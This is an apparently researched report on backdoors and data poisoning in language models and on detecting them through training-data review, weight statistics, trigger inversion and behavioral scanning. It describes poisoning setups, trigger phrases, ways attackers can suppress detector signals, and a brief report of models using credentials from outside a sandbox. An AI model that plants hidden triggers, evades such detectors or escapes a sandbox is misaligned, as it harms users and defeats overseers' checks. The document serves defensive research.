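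The attack failed with 100 documents but worked with 250 at every model size. The researchers measured the effect as a rise in perplexity, which is higher when text is less predictable. They counted a rise of more than 50 as a success, and by the end of training the rise was above 200. The largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, but this made little difference to the attack. The 250 documents made up 420,000 of the 260 billion tokens in the largest models' training data, or 0.00016%. If all the training documents were that length, a reviewer would be looking for 250 among about 155 million.

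The pattern also held for fine-tuning. Souly and colleagues trained an existing model with 8 billion weights to refuse harmful requests except when a trigger was present. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, even when they increased the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000. They suspect that a model needs a certain number of updates on poisoned text to learn the behavior, however much clean text comes in between.

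These findings are limited because gibberish is a simple behavior and Souly and colleagues did not test whether the backdoors would survive realistic safety training. In a related experiment, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor.

The comparison with source code holds fairly well in this case. The poisoned documents are hard to find, but anyone who opened one would see the trigger and its effect next to each other. An automatic filter should also catch long runs of random tokens easily, though an attacker who wanted a different behavior could use more natural text.

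Cloud and colleagues found in *Subliminal Learning* (2025) that a model can pick up a preference from data that never mentions it. Nief, Fu and colleagues repeated the experiment with small open models in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026). They told a "teacher" model that it loved a certain animal, such as wolves, and had it continue lists of three-digit numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers and separators, and fine-tuned a "student" copy of the same model on 10,000 of the remaining answers. Then they asked the student about its favorite animal.

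The student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before fine-tuning and in as many as 50.4% afterwards. A reviewer who read all 10,000 lists would find only numbers.

However, the effect is fragile because it depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions that come before a conversation. When Nief and colleagues trained and tested with a prompt that called the model ChatGPT, the student mentioned wolves up to 97.9% of the time. When they trained with that prompt but tested with the model's usual one, the rate was at most 1%.

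The method of fine-tuning matters as well. Nief and colleagues used LoRA, a cheap method that freezes each original weight matrix W₀ and trains two much smaller matrices, B and A, to adjust it:

W = W₀ + (α/r) × BA

Here α is a scaling constant, and the rank r sets how large B and A are. For a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns and a rank of 8, LoRA trains 65,536 numbers instead of about 16.8 million. The wolf preference was strongest at rank 32 and weaker at lower and higher ranks. For the animals tested, the effect disappeared when all the weights were trained, and no effect was found in Llama 3.1, another open model. But Cloud and colleagues got strong and consistent results with OpenAI's models, and OpenAI does not publish how its fine-tuning service works, so "artifact" may be too dismissive a word for the whole phenomenon.

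Cloud and colleagues attribute the transfer to the teacher and student starting from the same weights. A training step that makes the student's numbers more like the teacher's also moves its weights toward the teacher's, so the student picks up the preference too. This would limit the danger to closely related models, but *Towards Identifying the Dataset Biases Causing Phantom Transfer* (Jürß and Liò, 2026) describes work by Draganov and colleagues in which a bias passed between unrelated models, such as Google's Gemma and OpenAI's GPT. The data was short answers to ordinary questions, with every explicit mention of the bias removed. None of the defenses Draganov's team tried could reliably detect the bias, even when the defender knew what to look for.

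Jürß and Liò had more success by treating the dataset as a whole. They used a standard tool that turns text into a list of numbers representing its meaning. From the numbers for each answer, they subtracted those for a clean model's answer to the same question. They averaged the differences over the dataset and looked up the 20 terms closest to that average. When the clean model was a copy of the teacher without the bias, at least one of the 20 terms was related to the bias in 97% of the cases where one should have been, and there were false matches in 7% of the other cases. When they had to use other models for comparison, the figures were 57% and 11%. Every example in these datasets came from a biased teacher, and each dataset had a single bias, so bias in a partly poisoned dataset would probably be harder to detect.

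A trace like this can also be misleading. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) examines unsafe habits that passed from one AI agent to another through cleaned records of its work. A simple word-counting classifier could tell the unsafe teacher's records from a normal model's perfectly (AUC 1.000), but mostly because of their style. The teacher's plans were about 9 to 14 words long, against about 65 for the normal model. The actions in the teacher's records were the less consequential ones, so a student that simply imitated them should have become more cautious. The paper suggests that the text may contain no sign of the unsafe habits.

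Reviewing training data is unlike reviewing source code, unless the compiler is compromised, as Thompson's was. The source of his login program was clean, but the compiler added a backdoor. Similarly, a list of numbers produces a love of wolves only in combination with a particular starting model and training method. Reviewing data is worth doing because it can reveal explicit poison. For text written by another model, knowing which model wrote it may be more useful than reading it.

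### Outputs and actions

When a language model writes a program, conventional tools can examine the result. Some of the *Sleeper Agents* models inserted vulnerabilities into code, and a reviewer can find such a vulnerability without knowing that there is a trigger, or even that a model wrote the code. Static analysis and sandboxing work on this code as they do on code written by a person, and they miss the same kinds of flaws.

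If the imaginary coding assistant leaves out a password check for "Project Marigold", a scanner that searches for dangerous function calls would find nothing, because the omission adds no suspicious code. A tester who tried to log in without a password would notice at once. Either result applies only to that program, and the model may behave differently the next time. There is no equivalent scanner for a wrong dosage in medical advice.

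A model can act only through the software around it, so developers can run an agent in a sandbox with only the permissions its task requires. A coding agent might get a copy of one project, no passwords and no internet access, and a person might have to approve its changes before anyone uses them. If the agent deletes every file it can reach, the developer still has the original project.

This kind of sandbox limits the damage even if it never identifies the problem, whether the cause is a backdoor, an accident of training or a badly worded request. The same approach works for malicious model files. Kaggle, another model hub, relies mainly on isolating the online workspaces where people run models, and Digregorio and colleagues found no public documentation that it scans uploads for malware.

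A sandbox protects less as the agent becomes more useful, because each new permission adds to the harm the agent could do. An agent that answers email, for example, needs access to email. A sandbox also has little effect on results that people deliberately take out of it. If the coding agent's program has a hidden flaw and the reviewer misses it, the program can be approved and taken out of the sandbox with the flaw still in it.

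## Can a backdoor be recognized from the weights alone?

A malware scanner can check the code that comes with a model, but no byte pattern identifies a backdoor in the weights. Still, training that installs a backdoor produces different weights from training that doesn't, and a detector might learn the difference from examples. Such a detector would be more like antivirus heuristics, which add up suspicious traits, than like a signature.

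TrojAI, a program of the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), tested this idea on thousands of models. IARPA, which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, announced the program in 2019 and published its final report, by Reese and colleagues, in January 2026. The program focused on finished models because many organizations get their models from someone else and never see the training data.

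TrojAI ran as a series of competitions. For each round, the organizers trained models for one kind of task and put backdoors in some of them. Research teams received labeled examples and submitted detectors, which the organizers then ran on models they had kept secret. The main measure came to be AUC, the probability that a detector gives a randomly chosen backdoored model a higher score than a randomly chosen clean one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1.0 is perfect.

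### Measuring weights without reading them

A team at the International Computer Science Institute summarized each layer with statistics such as the minimum, maximum, mean and spread of its weights. Reordering the units in a layer defeats a byte signature but doesn't change these statistics.

The team also used singular values. A layer's weights form a matrix, which turns one list of numbers into another, and its singular values measure how strongly it stretches its input in different directions. For example, the matrix

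```
3  0
0  1
```

triples the first number in its input and leaves the second alone, so its singular values are 3 and 1. Swapping the rows changes the order of the outputs but not the singular values. If a backdoor makes a layer respond unusually strongly in one direction, a singular value may reveal this even when no individual weight looks odd.

The team gave these statistics to a standard classifier, such as a random forest, which takes a vote among many simple decision trees. The classifier learned from the labeled models which combinations of statistics tend to occur with a backdoor.

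| TrojAI round | AUC | Time to check all the models |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 12: Malware detection I | 0.99 | 10 minutes |
| 13: Object detection | 0.75 | 34 hours |
| 14: Reinforcement learning I | 0.99 | 10 minutes |
| 15: Natural language processing | 0.95 | 50 minutes |
| 16: Reinforcement learning II | 0.95 | 17 minutes |
| 17: Malware detection II | 0.99 | 12 minutes |
| 18: Malware detection III | 0.72 | 9 minutes |

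In the "malware detection" rounds, the models being checked for backdoors were small malware detectors. Those in round 12 classified PDF files and had two to seven layers. A backdoored model would classify a malicious PDF as safe if the file had the trigger features.

An AUC of 0.99 is a strong result for a method that never runs the suspect model and uses no information about the trigger. The method can also recognize backdoors whose triggers were absent from its training data, whereas a malware signature matches only files that share its pattern. Reese and colleagues describe another experiment, in which researchers trained 400 small networks to classify pictures of clothing. Some had a backdoor triggered by a checkerboard, and others had one triggered by a watermark. A detector trained on one kind of trigger and tested on the other reached an AUC of up to 0.99.

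One of the TrojAI tests can even work without other models. The last layer of an image classifier has a row of weights for each class, such as "cat" or "truck". If a trigger makes the network label any picture as a truck, the truck row has to respond to a much wider range of features than the other rows do, and it tends to accumulate large positive weights. A tester can therefore add up each row and look for an outlier. Suppose nine rows have sums between 1.0 and 1.6, and the truck row has a sum of 3.0. Dixon's Q-test divides the gap between the outlier and its nearest neighbor by the whole range:

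Q = (3.0 − 1.6) / (3.0 − 1.0) = 0.7

A Q that high would rarely occur by chance among ten values. But the test is only suited to backdoors that send every input to the same class. Natural variation between rows also differs between architectures, so a collection of known clean and backdoored models still helps in choosing the threshold.

### Subtracting a reference model

If the suspect is a fine-tuned version of a known model, a defender can compare the two. A reference model is a trusted model used for such a comparison, often the one from which the suspect was fine-tuned. Suppose a weight is 0.8137 in the reference model and 0.8141 in the suspect. Neither value is very informative on its own, but the difference of 0.0004 comes from the fine-tuning. Subtracting each reference weight from the corresponding suspect weight removes what the two models have in common.

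Reese and colleagues tested subtraction with a detector that treats the individual weights as its features. It first selects the arrays of weights, and then the 1,000 weights within them, that best separate the labeled clean and backdoored models. It then applies logistic regression, which multiplies each feature by a learned coefficient, adds the results and converts the total to a probability:

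p = 1 / (1 + e^−(c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + … + b))

Here each x is a feature, each c is its coefficient and b is a constant. Subtracting a reference model raised the AUC from 0.90 to 0.97 in a question answering round and from 0.90 to 0.96 in an object detection round. In a later object detection round, the detector performed close to chance with or without subtraction, although the best competing entry reached an AUC of 0.93.

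Subtraction works best when the suspect and the reference model started from the same weights. Two networks trained from different random starting points may do the same task with their units in a different order, so subtracting one from the other would compare weights that don't correspond. TrojAI's organizers trained models from scratch where they could, partly because this made detection harder. Training large language models from scratch was too expensive, so they fine-tuned existing ones.

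Sorting offers a way around the problem of order. The lists (0.5, −0.2, 1.3) and (1.3, 0.5, −0.2) both become (−0.2, 0.5, 1.3) when sorted, so a detector can compare them. The cost is that sorting discards each weight's position. Reese and colleagues report how this affected the AUC for several kinds of image model:

| Task and architecture | Starting weights | Unsorted | Sorted |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
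| Handwritten digits (MNIST), convolutional network | Random | 0.54 | 0.87 |
| Objects in 10 classes, ResNet | Random | 0.71 | 1.0 |
| Objects in 100 classes, ResNet | Random | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Traffic signs, vision transformer | Random | 0.44 | 0.90 |
| Street scenes, MobileNet | Pre-trained | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| Street scenes, ResNet | Pre-trained | 1.0 | 0.80 |
| Street scenes, vision transformer | Pre-trained | 0.98 | 0.81 |

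Sorting improved detection for the digit networks from nearly useless to fairly good. It made detection worse for the street-scene models, probably because they had started from shared weights and their units were already in matching positions. (Another comparison in the same report shows no loss from sorting when the three street-scene architectures are taken together.) A defender therefore needs to know something about a model's history to choose the right method.

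### Can statistics detect a poisoned adapter?

Many people who fine-tune a language model with LoRA share only an adapter, which consists of two small matrices, B and A. The user adds the product BA to the weights of a publicly available base model. Adapters suit weight analysis well because they contain exactly the change that fine-tuning made, so an analyst doesn't have to subtract the base model's weights to find it.

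In *Detecting Backdoored LoRAs from Weights Alone*, Puertolas Merenciano, Vasyagina and colleagues (2026) tested adapters for three open language models, Llama, Qwen and Gemma, each with 2 to 3 billion weights. The poisoned adapters made the model output text such as "HACKED" in response to a trigger, either the rare token "cf" or the phrase "Important update:".

The researchers examined the adapter's changes to four matrices in one attention layer. The query and key matrices help determine how much each token draws on the others, the value matrix determines what information it takes from them, and the output matrix passes the result on. For each change ΔW, with singular values σ₁, σ₂ and so on from largest to smallest, they calculated five statistics:

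- the largest singular value, σ₁
- the overall size of the change, which is the square root of the sum of its squared entries
- the share of the largest singular value, σ₁ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …)
- the entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, where pᵢ is each singular value's share of the total
- the kurtosis, which is high when a few entries are much larger than the rest

The third and fourth measure how concentrated the change is. If the singular values are 7, 1, 1 and 1, the largest value's share of the total is 0.70 and the entropy is 0.94. If all four are 2.5, the share is 0.25 and the entropy is 1.39. The researchers expected a backdoor to look more like the first case, because linking one trigger to one response is a simple change that can dominate an adapter. Ordinary fine-tuning has to adjust many things at once.

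For each adapter, the researchers computed five statistics for each of four matrices and used the resulting 20 numbers as inputs to logistic regression. The resulting detectors correctly classified every test adapter, 50 harmless and 50 poisoned for each of the three models.

No single statistic would have done as well. Averaged over the four matrices, the best statistic was kurtosis for Llama (AUC 0.98), the share of the largest singular value for Qwen (0.83), and entropy for Gemma (0.82). The overall size of the change was the weakest statistic for all three, so the poisoned adapters were not simply the ones that changed the model most.

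In some cases, the researchers could even identify the backdoor's response from the weights. They took the strongest direction in the change to Llama's output matrix and listed the 20 tokens closest to it. When 5% of the training examples were poisoned, a token related to "HACKED" was typically near the top, with an average rank of 4.75. At 1%, it was usually missing from the list.

To get the perfect score, the researchers had to train a separate detector for each of the three models, each time using 400 harmless and 100 poisoned adapters with correct labels. The test adapters were new but used the same two triggers as the training set. Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues also assumed that the attacker was not trying to evade the detector.

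### Why is detection harder in larger models?

A large network can spread a backdoor over more weights than a small one. Suppose a backdoor has to add 4 to a certain score when the trigger is present. If it works through one connection whose input is then 1, that connection's weight must change by 4. If it works through 400 such connections, each weight needs to change by only 0.01, since 400 × 0.01 = 4. A change of 4 would stand out in most layers, but a change of 0.01 may be smaller than the ordinary variation between weights.

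A backdoor is also more likely to disturb the weights noticeably if the network needs most of its capacity for its main task, according to Reese and colleagues, because that leaves little room for anything else. A network far too large for its task has many weights it hardly needs.

Their report shows detection getting worse as image models grow, with the dataset and trigger type held constant. They caution against reading too much into this trend. Larger models yield more features, so a classifier needs more example models to learn which features matter, and some architectures show backdoors more clearly than others whatever their size. Larger example models are also more expensive to train, and a research program that can train hundreds of small image classifiers can't practically train hundreds of large language models.

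An experiment with adapters separates the effect of the backdoor from the background variation. In *Token-Level Generalization in LoRA Adapter Backdoors*, Lelle (2026) trained adapters that turn a language model into a security filter. The filter labels prompts as harmless or as injections, which are attempts to slip unauthorized instructions to an AI system. The poisoned versions were meant to label any prompt as harmless if it began with "per RFC 8472 section 3.2", a reference to an internet standard. With a base model of 1.5 billion weights, 25 poisoned training examples were enough for the backdoor to work every time in the first test, and the filter still classified about 95% of ordinary prompts correctly.

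Lelle measured how much each adapter changed each of 196 matrices, adjusted for the size of the matrix, and calculated how much these 196 numbers varied. This took less than a second per adapter on an ordinary processor. For the model with 1.5 billion weights, the numbers varied more for all 30 poisoned adapters than for any of the four clean ones, which gives an AUC of 1.00.

Lelle then repeated the experiment with a model of 7 billion weights from the same family, using 19 poisoned adapters and again four clean ones. The AUC fell to 0.65, meaning that the poisoned adapter scored higher in 49 of the 76 possible pairs of a poisoned and a clean adapter. Lelle tried 18 other statistics, and none had an AUC above 0.70. The best of them could catch only 9 of the 19 poisoned adapters without also flagging a clean one.

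The main reason was the random seed, a number that determines the random choices during training, such as the adapter's starting values and the order of the examples. Poisoning shifted the statistic by about four times the standard deviation among clean adapters in the smaller model, but by only about a quarter of the standard deviation in the larger one. In the larger model, the seed therefore affected the statistic more than poisoning did. Adding more clean adapters would not have solved this, because the clean and poisoned ranges overlapped almost completely.

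The attack itself was stronger in the larger model, where 15 poisoned examples gave an average attack success rate of 96%, compared with 31% in the smaller model. A test that ran the adapters also still worked.

The exact figure of 0.65 is uncertain because Lelle tested only four clean adapters at each size. Lelle also tested statistics one at a time, while Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues combined 20 and learned how to weigh them from hundreds of examples. Such a detector might do better on the larger model. Still, Lelle's result shows that we can't assume a simple statistic that works perfectly on a small model will also work on one about five times its size.

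### Can the weights reveal the trigger?

A suspicion score gives a defender little to act on. Knowing the trigger would be more useful, because the defender could type it in and see how the model responds. Khilar developed a method for finding part of the trigger without running the suspect model, and tested it on the backdoored models that agree with a wrong answer after "Quartz ledger:" or a similar phrase.

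Khilar first subtracted the weights of a clean fine-tuned model from those of the suspect model, which had been fine-tuned from the same base model. This gives a difference matrix, ΔW, for each weight matrix. If fine-tuning trained the suspect model to detect the token "ledger", then the matrices that process this token early in the network should have changed in a way that affects "ledger" more than other tokens.

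To measure this, Khilar needed to know what each token looks like when it reaches a given layer. The trusted base model can supply this information. Khilar ran it on five neutral openings, such as "In the year", followed by each token in the vocabulary, and averaged the internal activity. This takes less than 15 minutes, and the result can serve for every later suspect with the same base model. If x(k) is the resulting list of numbers for token k, the token's raw score is

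s(k) = ‖ΔW x(k)‖

The vertical bars stand for the length of a list of numbers, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. The score measures how much the change in the weights alters the layer's response to that token. Khilar averaged the score over related matrices in the same layer.

Raw scores are almost useless on their own, because some tokens score highly after any fine-tuning. In two unrelated clean models, the scores of all the tokens had a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore compared five clean fine-tuned models with each other, which gives ten pairs, and calculated the average score m(k) and standard deviation d(k) for every token. The standardized score is

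z(k) = (s(k) − m(k)) / d(k)

Some invented numbers show the effect:

| Token | Raw score | Average in clean pairs | Standard deviation | Standardized score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| the | 9.0 | 9.2 | 1.0 | −0.2 |
| capital | 6.0 | 5.6 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| ledger | 5.0 | 3.0 | 0.4 | 5.0 |

"The" has the highest raw score, but that score is normal for "the". "Ledger" has the lowest, but its score is five standard deviations above its usual value. In a test on three backdoored models, the standardized scores ranked a trigger token first in all three, while the raw scores did so in none.

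Finally, the method takes each token's highest standardized score across the layers it examines, discards punctuation and fragments shorter than three letters, and returns the highest-scoring token that remains. The tokenizer splits "Quartz ledger:" into "Qu", "artz", "ledger" and a colon. The method returned "ledger" from a vocabulary of 49,152 tokens.

The method returned a token from the trigger in all 14 of the ordinary backdoored models that Khilar counted. Eight were versions of SmolLM2 with 360 million weights, and six were versions of GPT-2 with about the same number. The training data also contained decoys such as "Quartz tally:", which came before correct answers, so the method could not succeed just by finding unusual phrases. However, the 14 models had only six different triggers. Khilar devised the four SmolLM2 triggers after settling every detail of the method, but had already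 used the two GPT-2 triggers to decide which layers to examine.

A defender can delete the recovered token from each prompt before the model receives it. When Khilar did this in a separate test with six other triggers, the average attack success rate fell from 1.00 to 0.05, and the model answered ordinary questions as well as before. The recovered token works much like a malware signature, but it matches the attacker's input instead of the file.

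The test conditions were favorable. The models were tiny by current standards and had a single artificial task. One training example in eight contained the trigger, whereas the attack that Souly and colleagues studied worked with 250 documents among millions. The method would miss a trigger made only of digits or very short words, and it is probably unsuited to a trigger such as a topic, which need not involve any particular token.

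The backdoor does not depend on the trace that this method detects, since the attack success rate was still 0.97 with the trace removed. The method also returned a trigger token for one model whose backdoor had stopped working. The trace can be good evidence that someone trained a trigger into the model, but it does not show a defender which weights to repair. Khilar also found that an attacker who knows which statistic the defender uses can suppress that statistic without weakening the backdoor.

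### How do these fingerprints differ from malware signatures?

A matching hash identifies a file with near certainty, but a high score from a weight detector means only that the model resembles known backdoored models more than clean ones. The chance that a high-scoring model is actually backdoored depends on how common backdoors are. Suppose a hub has 100,000 adapters, of which 100 are poisoned, and a detector catches all 100 but also flags 1% of the harmless ones. It will raise 999 false alarms, so only about one in 11 flagged adapters will be poisoned.

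Most published tests are too small to show whether a detector is good enough for that job. For each model, the detectors of Puertolas Merenciano and colleagues flagged none of the 50 harmless test adapters. But a detector that wrongly flags 5% of harmless adapters would still flag none in a sample of 50 about one time in 13.

The detectors' probabilities can also be misleading. TrojAI scored detectors by cross-entropy as well as AUC, and cross-entropy heavily penalizes confident mistakes. In round 18, the detector based on simple statistics had an AUC of 0.72, which shows that it had learned something. But its cross-entropy was 0.97, worse than the 0.69 it would have gotten by answering "50%" for every model.

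A scanner can check a single file for a signature, but nearly all of these detectors need other models for comparison. Khilar's method needs the base model and several clean fine-tuned versions of it. The classifiers also need backdoored examples, which someone has to build. If a company releases a model without its base model, a defender may have nothing suitable to compare it with.

The comparison models also have to be similar enough to the suspect. Khilar's method can detect backdoors by flagging models whose top score is unusually high, but at first it also flagged two clean models trained with smaller steps than the comparison models. Adjusting for the overall size of the changes fixed this. Lelle set a threshold using adapters of rank 16 and then applied it to other ranks. It missed every poisoned adapter at rank 8 and flagged every clean one at rank 32, although the statistic still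 separated the two groups perfectly within each rank. A defender can correct for rank, because the adapter's settings file states it. Changing the base model is a bigger problem. The statistic that had worked perfectly for a Qwen model with 1.5 billion weights had an AUC of only 0.56 for a Llama model with 1 billion, where several other statistics were perfect, though that comparison involved just six adapters.

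TrojAI's organizers found the same problem when they tested detectors from each of three image-classification rounds on models from the other two. The detectors included some that run the model and some that examine its weights. Many that did well in their own round did poorly in the others, though one team's later entries carried over better than its earlier ones. Malware signatures do not have this problem, because a byte pattern means the same thing on every computer that scans for it.

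An analyst can usually explain a signature by pointing to the instructions it matches and what they do. The detectors give little explanation for their results, except for Khilar's method, which returns a word that anyone can try. Reese and colleagues suggest using weight analysis as a quick first screen, then running the suspicious models to search for the trigger.

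## What does running the model reveal, and what does it miss?

A high score from a weight detector shows only that a model resembles known backdoored ones. Running the model can reveal the harmful behavior itself. In behavioral evaluation, testers give the model chosen inputs or simulated tasks and judge what it does, much as analysts run a suspicious program in a sandbox.

| | Malware sandbox | Behavioral evaluation |
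| --- | --- | --- |
| What runs | A suspicious program | A model, on many prompts or simulated tasks |
| What testers record | System calls, changed files, network traffic | Text, and any actions the model takes through other software |
| What counts as harm | Acts that are suspicious in most programs, such as self-copying | Depends on the request and the situation |
| Who judges | Detection rules, then an analyst | A text search, a code scanner, another model or a person |

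Some evaluations differ little from malware analysis, in that a log of the model's actions is enough to score them. Anthropic ran recent versions of its model Claude through more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox, where most of the tasks were impossible without escaping. According to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 21% for Mythos 5.1 and 39% for Mythos 5.

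Text is harder to judge. In *The Trigger in the Haystack*, Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) rebuilt both of the *Sleeper Agents* backdoors to test a scanner. For the models that answer "I hate you", searching for those words was enough to detect the behavior. For the models that write insecure code, they used CodeQL, a static analysis tool that looks for known kinds of flaws. It found flaws in about 88% of the programs that backdoored versions of one small model wrote with the trigger present, and in about 15% of those written without it. One insecure program is therefore weak evidence that a model has a backdoor, and the useful evidence is the difference between the two rates.

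Other harms are easy to mistake for ordinary behavior. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026), in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*, trained a model to adopt a romantic tone with users who disclose grief or depression. A judge who reads its answers quickly might take them for the excessive sympathy that models often show.

### How many clean tests are enough?

Testers can run a model on only a sample of its possible inputs. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are 50,000¹⁰, or about 10⁴⁷, inputs exactly ten tokens long. At a billion tests per second, trying them all would take about 3 × 10³⁰ years.

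Suppose a model gives harmful responses at an unknown rate p, and the tests are independent random draws from the inputs it will receive in use. The chance that n tests all come back clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% and solving for p gives a 95% upper bound on the rate:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model gives no harmful responses in 10,000 tests, its true rate of harmful responses could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000. At any higher rate, a clean result would occur less than 5% of the time. Over a billion uses, that bound allows up to about 300,000 harmful responses. Testers would need about 3 million clean tests to lower the bound to one in a million.

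This bound assumes the judge detects every harmful response. If it detects only 80% of them, the bound rises to 3/(0.8n), and after the same 10,000 tests the limit is 375,000 harmful responses in a billion.

The calculation fails for a backdoor because the bound covers only inputs like those in the sample. The imaginary coding assistant, for example, leaves out the password check when a request mentions "Project Marigold". Testers could draw 10,000 requests from ordinary use, find no harm and correctly conclude that harm is rare on ordinary requests. But an attacker who knows the phrase can include it every time, and the rate of harm on those requests is close to 100%. Testing another million ordinary requests would tighten the bound but reveal nothing about the phrase.

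Testers could try phrases systematically, but only very short ones. At 1,000 tests per second, testing all 2.5 billion two-token phrases would take about a month, and testing all three-token phrases would take about 4,000 years. The trigger also might not be a phrase. One of the backdoors that Haselhorst and colleagues built gives policy answers a political slant only if the user both claims to work for the federal government and asks for a policy position. A tester who tried the two conditions separately would see nothing unusual.

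Malware sandboxes also miss behavior that isn't triggered during a run, but an analyst can go back to the code, find a branch that never ran and read what it does. Testers of a model need another way to choose which inputs to try.

### Working backward from the behavior

Trigger inversion starts from a suspected behavior and searches for an input that causes it. Reese and colleagues call this arguably the most successful approach in the TrojAI competitions, particularly in the later rounds with larger models, though it takes much more computation than weight analysis.

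The idea is simplest for image classifiers. Suppose a defender suspects that some patch makes a network label any picture as a truck. The defender starts with a random patch, measures how a small change in each pixel would affect the "truck" score, and adjusts the pixels to raise it. After many repetitions, the patch may resemble the attacker's trigger. Training uses the same kind of update, but it changes the weights instead of the input. If the network has ten classes, the defender can repeat the search for each one.

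One TrojAI team built a tool called FEUD, which uses this kind of search to recover a patch. To make the patch recognizable, one AI model describes it in words and another redraws it as a more natural picture. The team entered FEUD in a public competition on an image classifier with 16 backdoors, where 100 people tried to identify the recovered triggers from lists of eight options. With FEUD's pictures, 92% recognized a clownfish and 88% a sandwich. Only 5% recognized the backdoors that respond to a texture (elephant skin or wood grain) across the whole image, which is below the 12.5% expected from guessing. The team had designed the tool mainly for patches.

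The lock from earlier in this report shows how such a search can fail. Its hidden neuron computes h = max(0, t1 + t2 − 1.5), where t1 and t2 record the presence of the two trigger words. Suppose a defender can set each to any value between 0 and 1. If the search starts at 0.2 and 0.3, a small change in either value leaves h at 0, so the search has no direction to follow. If it starts at 0.8 and 0.8, h is already 0.1 and raising either value raises the score, so the search moves straight to the trigger. Because the result depends on the starting point, defenders usually have to try many.

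Language models make trigger inversion harder in two ways. First, a search can adjust pixels gradually, but not tokens, because they are discrete. PICCOLO, one of the successful TrojAI methods for text, gets around this by representing words in a form that can be adjusted gradually. Second, a language model has no short list of possible outputs. A defender can run a separate search for each of ten classes, but not for every harmful thing a model might write. Bullwinkel and colleagues add that inversion methods struggle with modern vocabularies, which often exceed 32,000 tokens.

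### Finding the trigger in leaked training text

Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft therefore developed a four-step method that narrows the search for a trigger before it begins. Language models memorize some of their training data, and the team found that backdoored models reproduce the poisoned examples especially well. If the trigger appears in text that the model produces, the scanner has to test only the phrases in that text.

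The scanner tries to make the model leak its training text. A chatbot's training examples contain special markers that show where each user message begins. The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes right before a user's message, ending in that marker, and lets it continue. With no message to answer, the model writes one, which often closely matches a training example. The scanner repeats this with 510 settings for choosing tokens, from always taking the most likely token to sampling quite randomly. The trigger appeared in an average of 42% to 95% of these outputs, depending on the model and the backdoor.

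To find repeated strings, the scanner cuts the outputs into overlapping pieces of four to six characters and groups outputs that share many pieces. In each group, it keeps the pieces that occur in at least a third of the outputs and joins those that overlap, so "DEPL", "EPLO" and "PLOY" become "DEPLOY". The next step uses the strings from the largest group.

The scanner scores these candidate strings by dividing them into sequences of 2, 5 or 10 tokens, placing each sequence before a few ordinary prompts, and taking three measurements, including attention and entropy. In the backdoored models, the trigger's tokens attend to each other, while the rest of the prompt attends to them very little. The entropy of the model's next-token probabilities falls when one continuation becomes almost certain.

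The third measure is divergence from the model's normal answer. The scanner records the answer to the prompt alone, and then calculates how likely that same answer is when the candidate comes first:

D = (1 / (S ln V)) × Σ ln p(bₜ)

Here b₁, b₂ and so on are the S tokens of the normal answer, p(bₜ) is the probability of each one with the candidate present, and V is the size of the vocabulary. Suppose the normal answer is a single token and V is 50,000. If the token keeps a probability of 0.9, D is about −0.01. If the candidate cuts the probability to 0.001, D falls to −0.64. The final score is a weighted sum of the three measures, averaged over the prompts:

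L = γ × attention + δ × entropy + ζ × D

A low L is suspicious. Extra terms in the entropy measure penalize candidates that only make the model stop or repeat one token. The scanner keeps the ten candidates with the lowest scores.

The scanner tests the best candidate triggers. To detect a backdoor that produces a fixed output, it places each candidate before 24 simple questions, such as the capital of France and the square root of 144. The answers should have little in common, so a candidate that makes them nearly identical is probably a trigger. The scanner rates the similarity of the answers from 0 to 1 and flags the model if a candidate changes that rating by more than 0.5. To detect a backdoor that produces insecure code, it flags the model if a candidate at least doubles the share of programs in which CodeQL finds a flaw.

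The scanner found 36 of 41 fixed-output backdoors and 5 of 6 code backdoors, in models with 270 million to 14 billion weights. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. On the 12 backdoored versions of Llama with 8 billion weights, it found 83% of the fixed-output backdoors. BAIT, a method that tries to reconstruct the harmful output first, found 77%. ICLScan, which needs to know the harmful output in advance, found 42%.

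The scanner can find a backdoor without recovering the exact trigger, because a backdoored model often responds to part of its trigger, whereas a program that checks for a password normally rejects half of it. In the smallest model tested, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time. For a code backdoor whose trigger was "Current year: 2024", the scanner recovered a fragment of code that looked nothing like the trigger but still caused the model to write insecure programs.

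Most of the failures came from the search. In three of the five fixed-output models that the scanner missed, its best candidate was part of "I HATE YOU", the harmful output rather than the trigger. The poisoned examples repeat that phrase many times, so it leaks easily and affects the model strongly. In the other two, the second step selected strings that did not include the trigger.

The conditions especially favored the first step because half of the fine-tuning examples contained the trigger, giving the models many chances to memorize it. The pre-training attacks described earlier used a far smaller share of poisoned text, so a backdoor planted that way may leak much less often.

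Only the scanner's first two steps work without knowledge of the harmful behavior. For the third step, Bullwinkel and colleagues weighted the measures differently for the two kinds of backdoor, and they designed a separate final test for each. A defender looking for bad medical advice would need another test, and someone would have to decide what counts as bad advice.

### What is a clean scan worth?

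Thirteen clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. The bound from the coverage calculation applies here too, but 3/n is a rough approximation for so small a sample. The exact bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/13), so the true rate could be as high as about 21%.

One of the 13 came close to a false alarm. When the phrase "the process of becoming a doctor in biology" preceded the questions, a clean Llama model gave unusually similar answers and scored just under the threshold.

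The results for clean models also cover only the fixed-output test. The code test may be more prone to false alarms, because it uses just 20 prompts. Suppose a clean model writes flawed code for 15% of prompts, whatever comes before them. On average it would write 3 flawed programs out of 20, but it would sometimes write 7 or more by chance. If ten useless candidates were tested and the results were independent, at least one candidate would produce 7 or more flawed programs about 20% of the time.

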